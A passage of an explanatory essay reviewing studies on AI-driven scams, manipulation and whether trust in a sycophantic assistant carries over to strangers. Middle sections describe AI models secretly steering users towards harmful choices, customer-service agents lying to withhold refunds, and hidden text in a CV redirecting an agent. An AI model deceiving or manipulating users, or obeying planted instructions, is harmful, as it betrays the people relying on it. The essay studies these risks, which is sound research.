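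After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so many participants had probably noticed something without acting on it. One had briefly suspected the AI because its replies were so "nice and caring", but believed its denial. Dana might overlook such warmth because she reads similar replies every evening, or she might notice it sooner because she knows how chatbots write.

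Both partners were warm, so the experiment doesn't show that warmth works better than coldness. Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI, so it may have gained trust by being more engaging. The partners also recommended different apps, and the human partners weren't experienced scammers. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left before the end, for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to the study. Only 22 remained, so the difference of six installations could be partly due to chance.

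Ethical limits made the test milder than a real scam. The researchers kept the conversations platonic, screened participants for severe distress, monitored the messages and stopped after a week. Afterwards they explained the deception and let participants delete their data. Nobody lost money, and installing a free app is a small favour, so we can't infer from the 46 per cent how many people would send their savings to a new friend.

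Software is also poor at detecting fraud when the scammer is friendly. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, which covered the friendly stages before any request for money. None of the tools correctly identified any of these conversations, but one caught nearly all the simulated tax scams, which were short, urgent and threatening.

### Steering people's choices

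Other experiments test whether AI systems with a hidden aim can change people's decisions. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to consider imaginary purchases or personal problems. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, and in the purchases one harmful option resembled an online scam. Participants rated the options before and after discussing them with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first tried to help. The second secretly steered people towards a harmful option, and the third did the same but was also given a list of psychological tactics.

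People who talked to the helpful version switched to a harmful option in roughly 30 per cent of purchase decisions, compared with about 60 per cent for both manipulative versions. For personal problems, the figures were 13 per cent and about 42 per cent.

The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched. The version with the list tried to charm people and create pleasant feelings much more than it used guilt. In the purchase scenarios, 29 per cent of people who talked to it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 per cent for the manipulative version without the list. The extra charm and other tactics may have made some people suspicious. But GPT-4o is friendly without any list, so this compares two fairly warm deceivers.

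A much larger project suggests that unpleasant tactics aren't necessary either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Most participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. The others read one-sided information cards. Relative to the cards, the model was most effective on investments, which is a bad sign for Dana.

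In the policy discussions, telling the model to use manipulative tactics raised the share of its replies that contained one from 9 to 30 per cent, but it didn't change people's minds more often. Appeals to fear and guilt went with less persuasion. The model may have used these appeals when people were already resisting. Although flattery was the tactic most associated with persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments, Akbulut and colleagues did not count flattery or warmth among their eight tactics, so their results don't show whether pleasantness works better.

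A pleasant conversation may not be enough by itself to steer people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a real e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book, and how many of their guesses about which books the system had promoted were right. People who noticed no bias scored zero on the second measure.

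| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 41% | 10% |

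People were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search engine, but the chatbot that gave neutral descriptions did not sell significantly more sponsored books. Choices changed sharply only when the chatbot argued for particular books. Like the warnings about sycophancy, the label improved people's awareness more than it changed their behavior. Hiding the chatbot's intent made it less persuasive but harder to detect, and a swindler faces the same trade-off.

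Readers followed a biased chatbot without noticing, but it isn't clear that it harmed them. Those it had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them.

### When the assistant changes sides

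Someone could turn Dana's assistant into the deceiver by tampering with it or with the documents it reads. The attacker would then benefit from her trust in the assistant, even if she had not become more trusting of strangers.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI agent misleads them. They gave 303 participants three tasks each, with help from agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV made the agent favour a particular job candidate. In another, the agent overstated the price of a travel option to push a competing company.

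When participants saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed something questionable and 2.7 per cent correctly identified the attack. A reminder beside every reply raised the share who noticed something to 20 per cent, and an alert that interrupted the task to 25 per cent.

The alert helped most when people could check the agent's work easily. It raised detection from 6 to 40 per cent for a flawed cover letter and from 10 to 50 per cent for a web search. For travel plans and emails, which took more effort to check, detection rose only from 8 or 9 to 15 per cent. An unfamiliar investment would also take effort to check. Many people use assistants to look for scams, so a swindler might hide instructions in his prospectus to make Dana's assistant approve it.

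Scepticism helped somewhat. Participants who said they relied on their own judgement noticed a problem 20 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the whole group. People who reported a definite or possible bad experience with AI noticed 9.5 per cent of attacks, compared with 5 per cent for those who reported none.

The evidence on trust is harder to interpret. Participants who had little trust in the agent during the task noticed 23 per cent of attacks, while more trusting participants noticed 7 per cent. But noticing an attack is itself a reason to lose trust. Trust measured before the tasks would be better evidence, but Li and colleagues report conflicting results for it. In one analysis, people who noticed an attack had started out less trusting. In another, people with high and low initial trust noticed attacks at almost the same rate, about 8 per cent.

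People who missed an attack often trusted AI agents more afterwards. Some took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them. An alert can therefore make Dana feel safer without helping her find the problem.

### Customers who trust by design

The differences between trusting and suspicious targets were larger in a simulation. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), AI customer-service agents dealt with AI-simulated customers who were owed something, such as a refund.

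Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the agent knew what the company owed the customer. In some conversations, the agent had only a business incentive to refuse, so any lie was its own initiative ("emergent" lying). In others, it had instructions to lie. A lie generally counted as successful if the customer didn't detect it and the agent withheld what the company owed. The table shows averages for the 11 AI models that lied most readily without instructions.

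| | Customer starts with low trust | Customer starts with high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent lies that succeeded | 18% | 58% |
| Emergent lies detected | 72% | 32% |
| Instructed lies that succeeded | 5% | 43% |
| Instructed lies detected | 95% | 57% |

The agents lied about 38 per cent of the time without instructions to lie and 91 per cent with them, and the customer's trust barely affected these rates. In 100 conversations, successful lies would therefore rise with trust from about 7 to 22 without instructions, and from about 5 to 39 with them.

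These figures don't show that trust makes real people easier to deceive, because the researchers designed the more trusting simulated customers to check less. The simulation shows how much harm a given reduction in checking could do under its rules. We still need to know how much less real people check when they trust someone, and Li and colleagues' conflicting results on initial trust leave that open. The customers also trusted the agent that lied to them, whereas Dana trusts an assistant that has nothing to do with the stranger.

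The simulation may understate the danger because the agents never saw the customer's level of trust, so they couldn't easily pick out trusting customers. Romance-baiting scammers do choose their targets, and spend most of their time on people who seem lonely and unsuspicious.

### Had the victims used assistants before?

None of these experiments first gave some people a sycophantic assistant and others a candid one, so they can't show which row of the first table is right. A few recorded participants' earlier use of AI or their attitudes to it.

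All of Zhan and colleagues' participants had used chatbots before, nearly all of them ChatGPT, so there were no non-users to compare them with. Gressel and colleagues asked people which assistants they used and for how many hours a week, but had only 22 participants, too few to learn much about the effect of that use. Sabour and colleagues measured attitudes to AI and found that people who trusted it more tended to make worse purchase decisions, though the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Akbulut and colleagues also asked about trust in AI, but only after the conversation, which could have changed the answers.

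In the most direct comparison, by Li and colleagues, people who used AI frequently or every day noticed 8 per cent of attacks, and less frequent users noticed 10 per cent. The difference is consistent with the worry that AI use weakens vigilance, but it was not statistically significant, and only 39 of the 303 participants were less frequent users.

Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because frequent users include both people who use a blunt coding tool every day and people whose assistant praises them every evening. These participants were also judging an AI agent that was helping them with a task, and people who overlook its mistakes may still be wary of a friendly stranger.

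## Does trust learned from one source carry over to others?

Dana's trust in her assistant helps the stranger only if it carries over to him. People sometimes judge one source by what they have learned from another, especially when the two seem alike. Researchers have studied this mostly between people or between AI systems, and hardly at all between an AI system and a person.

### Strangers who resemble someone

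FeldmanHall, Dunsmoor and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulus generalization as a mechanism for learning to trust*, tested whether people trust a stranger more if he looks like someone who has treated them well. Participants played a trust game, in which one player can hand money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player shares the proceeds or keeps them. Each participant played repeatedly with three partners, one very trustworthy, one somewhat trustworthy and one very untrustworthy, and then chose new partners for a second game. The researchers had secretly blended each new partner's face with that of one of the original three.

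Participants preferred strangers who resembled the trustworthy partner and avoided those who resembled the untrustworthy one. Both tendencies faded as the resemblance weakened. The same pattern of choices appeared in a second experiment, which included brain scans.

So a person's trust can carry over to a stranger without the person knowing why. If this works for writing as well as for faces, which is very uncertain, a swindler whose messages read like the assistant's, perhaps because a chatbot wrote them, might benefit from the trust the assistant has earned. The participants also knew almost nothing else about their new partners, so a faint resemblance could decide whether they trusted them. Dana has more to go on, since the stranger has mentioned an investment.

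In *Trust over repeated interactions*, Chang, Abascal and Baldassarri (2026) used a trust game with 1,255 White Americans to study how trust spreads within ethnic groups. Nearly all the participants played the sender, who had ten tokens worth 50 cents and could send none, five or all of them to a partner. The partner was a computer program presented as a White or Latino person. The amount sent was multiplied, and the program either returned a little more than half of the result or kept everything.

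Some participants then chose between a White and a Latino partner for a second round. Among those whose first partner was Latino, 46.6 per cent chose another Latino partner after fair treatment and 36.1 per cent after unfair treatment. Among those whose first partner was White, 62.5 per cent chose another White partner after fair treatment and 57.3 per cent after unfair treatment. Chang and colleagues conclude that members of the majority generalize more from partners of another ethnicity than from partners of their own.

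The evidence for that difference is weak. In the regression, the estimated effect of a Latino partner's behaviour (−0.45 on a log-odds scale) was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the effect of a White partner's behaviour was nearly as large (−0.42). The clearest result came from people who had initially sent half their tokens. Of these, 23.4 per cent chose another Latino partner after unfair treatment by a Latino partner, compared with 42.1 per cent after fair treatment, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

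Other participants could not choose their second partner and decided only how much to send. The first partner's behaviour did not significantly affect the amount, even though the two rounds were only minutes apart. This is closer to Dana's situation, because the stranger wrote to her and she did not pick him from a list.

Duncan, Tölch and colleagues (2023), in *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, describe a process that may explain such limited carry-over. As people deal with a particular person, they stop relying on the general trust they extend to strangers and develop trust specific to that person. On this account, Dana would develop trust specific to the assistant over the six months but would still approach the next stranger with the same general trust as before.

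Their own experiment suggests that the separation is incomplete. Seventy-three White participants in Germany played a trust game with six White and six Arab partners. Fair partners returned money 75 per cent of the time and unfair ones 25 per cent. Participants at first rated the White partners as more trustworthy, but this bias had disappeared by the end of the game, and the change extended to a small set of new faces. However, coloured shapes during the game marked each partner's ethnicity and fairness, to help participants learn about groups as well as individuals. Dana has no comparable cue that the assistant and the stranger belong to the same group.

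### From one AI system to the next

The narrowest kind of carryover is from one use of an assistant to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time about grammar, 60 per cent about travel plans and 90 per cent about pictures. Participants learned the correct answer after every question and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

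Participants' estimates of the assistant's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. When someone's final estimate for one task was ten points higher, their first estimate for the next was three to four points higher. Some of this may come from people who give generous estimates for everything. But the researchers controlled the assistant's actual accuracy, and its accuracy on the previous task predicted participants' first estimate for the next one in an analysis that left out their earlier estimates.

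Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response. That seems too strict, since the assistant was the same throughout and success at one task is some evidence of general quality. But roughly two thirds of the difference disappeared between tasks even with the same assistant, which matters more for Dana.

People's opinions of one AI system also carry over to others. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an assistant at work who was either a person or an AI. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted everyone else's work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely the assistant's whole group was to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

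| Group | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, with about 720 people, sabotage by one assistant damaged the reputation of similar assistants, whether human or AI. In the second, with 684 people, it damaged the reputation of AIs in general but not of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another but know from experience that humans vary. They also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, in which an AI's mistakes in running welfare programmes lowered opinions of other AIs more than a person's mistakes lowered opinions of other people.

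These results suggest that trust is less likely to carry over to the stranger. If even a saboteur does not change what people think of humans in general, months with a pleasant AI assistant probably won't either. Participants in the second study also rated the group the assistant did not belong to. When Manoli and colleagues included those ratings in their analysis, the results were consistent, which suggests that the AI's misconduct had not simply made people think worse of everyone.

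But Dana may put the stranger in a narrower group than humanity, such as friendly people who give advice online. The first study found that reputations do spread within narrow human groups, so if she puts her assistant in the same group, the stranger could benefit from her trust in it. The experiments don't show whether people group sources this way. They used imagined misconduct and measured moral opinions, which may not predict whether someone spots a lie.

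In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 participants ask an AI for advice on everyday topics such as managing money, while it secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. About half saw an interface that pointed out the AI's manipulation tactics as it used them. Before and after the experiment, all participants rated AI assistants in general on competence, honesty and concern for users' interests, and said whether they would act on an assistant's advice without checking it.

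All four ratings fell in both groups, though the fall was least clear for concern about users' interests among people who had seen no warnings. However, the second round of ratings came after the researchers had told everyone that the AI was manipulating them, and no group talked to an honest AI for comparison. Being told about the manipulation may have lowered the ratings more than the conversation did. Before they were told, people who had seen no warnings still rated their trust in the AI's intentions at 5.02 out of 7, compared with 3.51 among people who had seen warnings.

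Smith and colleagues also asked participants at the start how much they trusted other people. They did not repeat the question at the end, so we can't tell whether interacting with a manipulative AI also made participants warier of people.

### Does distrust spread more readily than trust?

Most of the research on AI begins with a system that makes mistakes or does harm, whereas Dana's assistant has only been pleasant. If distrust spreads more readily than trust, we would overestimate from these studies how much her good opinion of it would carry over to other sources.

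We might expect such an imbalance because good treatment is weaker evidence than bad treatment. Suppose Dana thinks that 80 per cent of a certain kind of source are honest, and that honest ones treat her well 90 per cent of the time. Dishonest ones do so 40 per cent of the time, because they often need to make a good impression. One good experience raises her estimate of the chance that a source is honest from 80 to 90 per cent, while one bad experience lowers it to 40. She learns less from good treatment because she expected it and because dishonest sources can provide it too. If she generalizes to similar sources, her trust in them should also fall more after a bad experience than it rises after a good one.

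In the experiment by Duncan and colleagues, participants changed their opinions most about White partners who behaved unfairly, whom they had expected to trust. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research in which bad encounters with members of another group had more influence than good ones, partly because people dismissed a pleasant individual as an exception. According to Technology Networks' *Pavlovian Influence*, participants in the study of blended faces distrusted even strangers who looked only slightly like the untrustworthy partner.

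None of these experiments directly compares how readily trust and distrust spread. Chang and colleagues had no group whose first partner behaved neutrally, so the gap between 46.6 and 36.1 per cent could come from gratitude, resentment or both. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that trust and distrust both spread. Distrust probably spreads more readily, but these experiments don't show by how much.

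Trust might also attach to a cue instead of a source. *Victimization experiences and the stabilization of victim sensitivity* considers how people who have been exploited may come to expect exploitation in other situations. It describes several kinds of associative learning that could be involved. A person may learn that a certain sign comes before harm or that their own action leads to it, or may come to dislike anything that accompanied the harm.

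Pleasant experiences could work similarly. Dana might learn that a compliment usually comes before an enjoyable conversation, or that going along with a suggestion brings more praise. A friendly opening might then relax her, whoever wrote it. This could happen even though opinions about an individual rarely spread to people in general, because she wouldn't need to form any opinion about people. But this extrapolates from research on harm, and harm usually makes a stronger impression than pleasant experiences do.

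### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

One long experiment has tested how a sycophantic assistant affects people's other relationships. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The assistants all used the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, while the neutral one presented several perspectives. Because ordinary replies lean towards agreement, the researchers had the model revise the neutral assistant's replies to remove any validation.

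In the first study, 228 people said what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted understanding (d = 0.77) and reassurance (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Here d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, not the d′ of signal detection. In the second study, 391 people discussed such a problem with one of the assistants. They rated the sycophantic one higher on understanding (d = 0.54) and reassurance (d = 0.73) but no higher on practical advice.

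The third study asked 592 people to think about raising the same problem afterwards with a particular friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). Someone who feels that way has less reason to get a second opinion from a person close to them. But the study didn't measure whether participants later had the conversation.

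In the three-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it, each about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The table compares the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one.

| Outcome with the sycophantic assistant | Difference (d) | Statistically significant |
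|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Preference for close others over AI as advisers | 0.19 weaker | Yes |
| Gap between feeling understood by people and by the AI | 0.25 narrower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

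The significant differences are small. Average satisfaction with social contact was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The trial can't show whether the sycophantic assistant made people less satisfied than they would have been with no assistant, because satisfaction was measured only in the surveys between the first and last, which the no-AI group didn't take.

The trial did not measure vigilance or trust in strangers, so the 0.20 figure is not an estimate of how much easier it became to deceive participants.

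The study by Ibrahim and colleagues shows that an assistant can change how people experience someone else. Participants who used the sycophantic assistant became less satisfied with other people, whereas they should have become more satisfied if their good feelings about the assistant had carried over. They seem to have used the assistant as a standard of comparison. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this narrowing accounted for about 41 per cent of the effect on satisfaction, although this kind of analysis can't establish the cause. A further experiment with 1,099 people gave no sign that talking to the sycophantic assistant made them blame the other person more in a quarrel.

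This kind of comparison could still help a swindler. Even if Dana trusted people in general no more than before, a stranger who always seemed to understand would meet the new standard better than her brother would.

The trial offers little evidence that months of agreement make people overconfident. Participants with the sycophantic assistant did not become more certain of their views than those with the neutral one, and did not rate themselves significantly further above average. Earlier experiments had found that single conversations with validating chatbots inflated people's self-ratings. With about 340 people in each group, the trial could not rule out effects up to about 0.15 larger or smaller than those it found.

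The effects were also no stronger among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high initial trust in AI advice. People may choose a sycophantic assistant for themselves. In the last study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful.

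### How far the assistant's influence should reach

Dana's experience with the assistant should affect her view of another source more if that source seems similar to the assistant, and less if she already knows a lot about sources of that kind, since one new experience then counts for less. Other AI systems probably seem more similar to the assistant than people do, and Dana has known people all her life but AI systems for only a few years. Both factors therefore suggest that her experience will carry over more to other AI systems than to people.

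| Source | What it shares with her assistant | Evidence of carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| The same assistant on another subject | Everything except the subject | Biswas and colleagues found that about a third of the difference in estimates carried over |
| Another AI system | The kind of system, and often its manner | Manoli and colleagues found that misconduct by one AI lowered opinions of all AIs |
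| A stranger online | The medium, and perhaps a friendly manner | None from AI to strangers, though trust spreads between people who look alike |
| A person met face to face | Perhaps a friendly manner | None for trust, though Ibrahim and colleagues found lower satisfaction with social contact |

Suppose each step down this list passes on a third of the effect. Biswas and colleagues measured something like this only for the first step, so the other steps are guesses. If six months had raised Dana's trust in her assistant by 30 points out of 100, her trust in it on a new subject would rise by 10 points, in another AI system by about 3, in an online stranger by about 1, and in someone she met face to face by about a third of a point.

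A swindler can change his place in this order by sending Dana to a "financial assistant" that he controls, because it has more in common with her own assistant than he does.

If Dana has instead learned to relax at a particular cue, the order matters much less. A gushing acquaintance might then benefit more from Dana's lowered vigilance than a curt chatbot would. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by varying both what the new source is and how it behaves.

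### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have given people a sycophantic assistant for weeks and then tested how well they detect deception by someone else. Ibrahim and colleagues came close, and if they had added a suitable test of vigilance at the end, their trial would have had about a 74 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2.

A direct test needs at least three groups: one using a sycophantic assistant, one using a neutral assistant, and one using no assistant. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of sycophancy, provided the assistants are equally warm. Comparing the neutral group with the no-AI group shows whether using a fluent, helpful assistant changes vigilance by itself. Researchers should test every participant's vigilance at the start and again after several weeks.

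The final task should look like an unrelated study run by someone else. Otherwise participants may reasonably assume that the new sources are as reliable as the old one. They could receive 100 messages over two weeks from people and AI systems they have not encountered. Both the friendly and the curt senders would include honest and deceptive ones. Participants would judge each message and decide whether to risk a little real money on it. They could not consult their assistant, because its advice would hide any change in their own judgement.

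Only about ten of the messages should be deceptive, since a task full of fraud could make everyone suspicious again. Using so few sacrifices little precision. For someone like Dana, who flags 60 per cent of deceptive messages and 10 per cent of honest ones, ten deceptive messages among 100 would give a slightly more precise estimate of d′ than 20 deceptive and 20 honest messages. The 90 honest messages give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, which makes up for having fewer hits to count.

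The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 on participants' d′ or c therefore requires about 390 people per group, and detecting d = 0.1 requires about 1,570. If roughly 16 per cent of participants left early, as in the AI groups of the three-week trial, a study with three groups would have to recruit about 1,400 people to detect the larger effect and 5,600 to detect the smaller one.

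These figures are optimistic, because each person's score is partly noise. If half the variation in measured d′ came from noise, a true effect of 0.2 would appear as 0.14, and each group would need about 785 people. The effect would also be hard to notice in any one person. If people's true d′ varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect would lower Dana's d′ from 1.5 to 1.4, and she would miss about 42 per cent of deceptive messages instead of 40. If an equally large effect changed c instead, her miss rate would rise from 40 to about 44 per cent.

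The researchers should also decide beforehand what would count as evidence against carry-over. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a null result counted only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lay below d = 0.15. Under the same rule, a study of harm with about 700 people per group would have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an effect of that size if the true effect were zero.

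To test for overconfidence, the experiment would sometimes let participants look up a sender or ask another person before risking their money. The table shows what each view predicts for people who had the sycophantic assistant, compared with those who had the neutral one.

| View | Judging messages alone | When they can check first |
|---|---|---|
| Constant agreement makes deception seem rare | Higher c for all sources, same d′ | More money lost, because fewer messages seem worth checking |
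| Flattery comes to seem normal | Lower d′ for friendly sources, little change for curt ones | More money lost to friendly deceivers |
| People judge each source separately | No difference | No difference |
| Experience of flattery makes people wary | Lower c for flattering sources | More checks on flatterers |
| Overconfidence or a lost second opinion | No difference | Fewer checks on messages they find equally suspicious, and more money lost |

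The researchers should also ask participants whether their assistant flattered them, because the prediction of greater wariness applies only to people who noticed.

The researchers should analyze the first few deceptive messages separately, because people may become watchful again as soon as something seems wrong. An average over two weeks could then show almost no effect even if the early messages had fooled people. Those messages matter most for Dana, because the stranger needs to fool her only once. Each person sees only a few of them, so the researchers would have to vary their order and compare groups.
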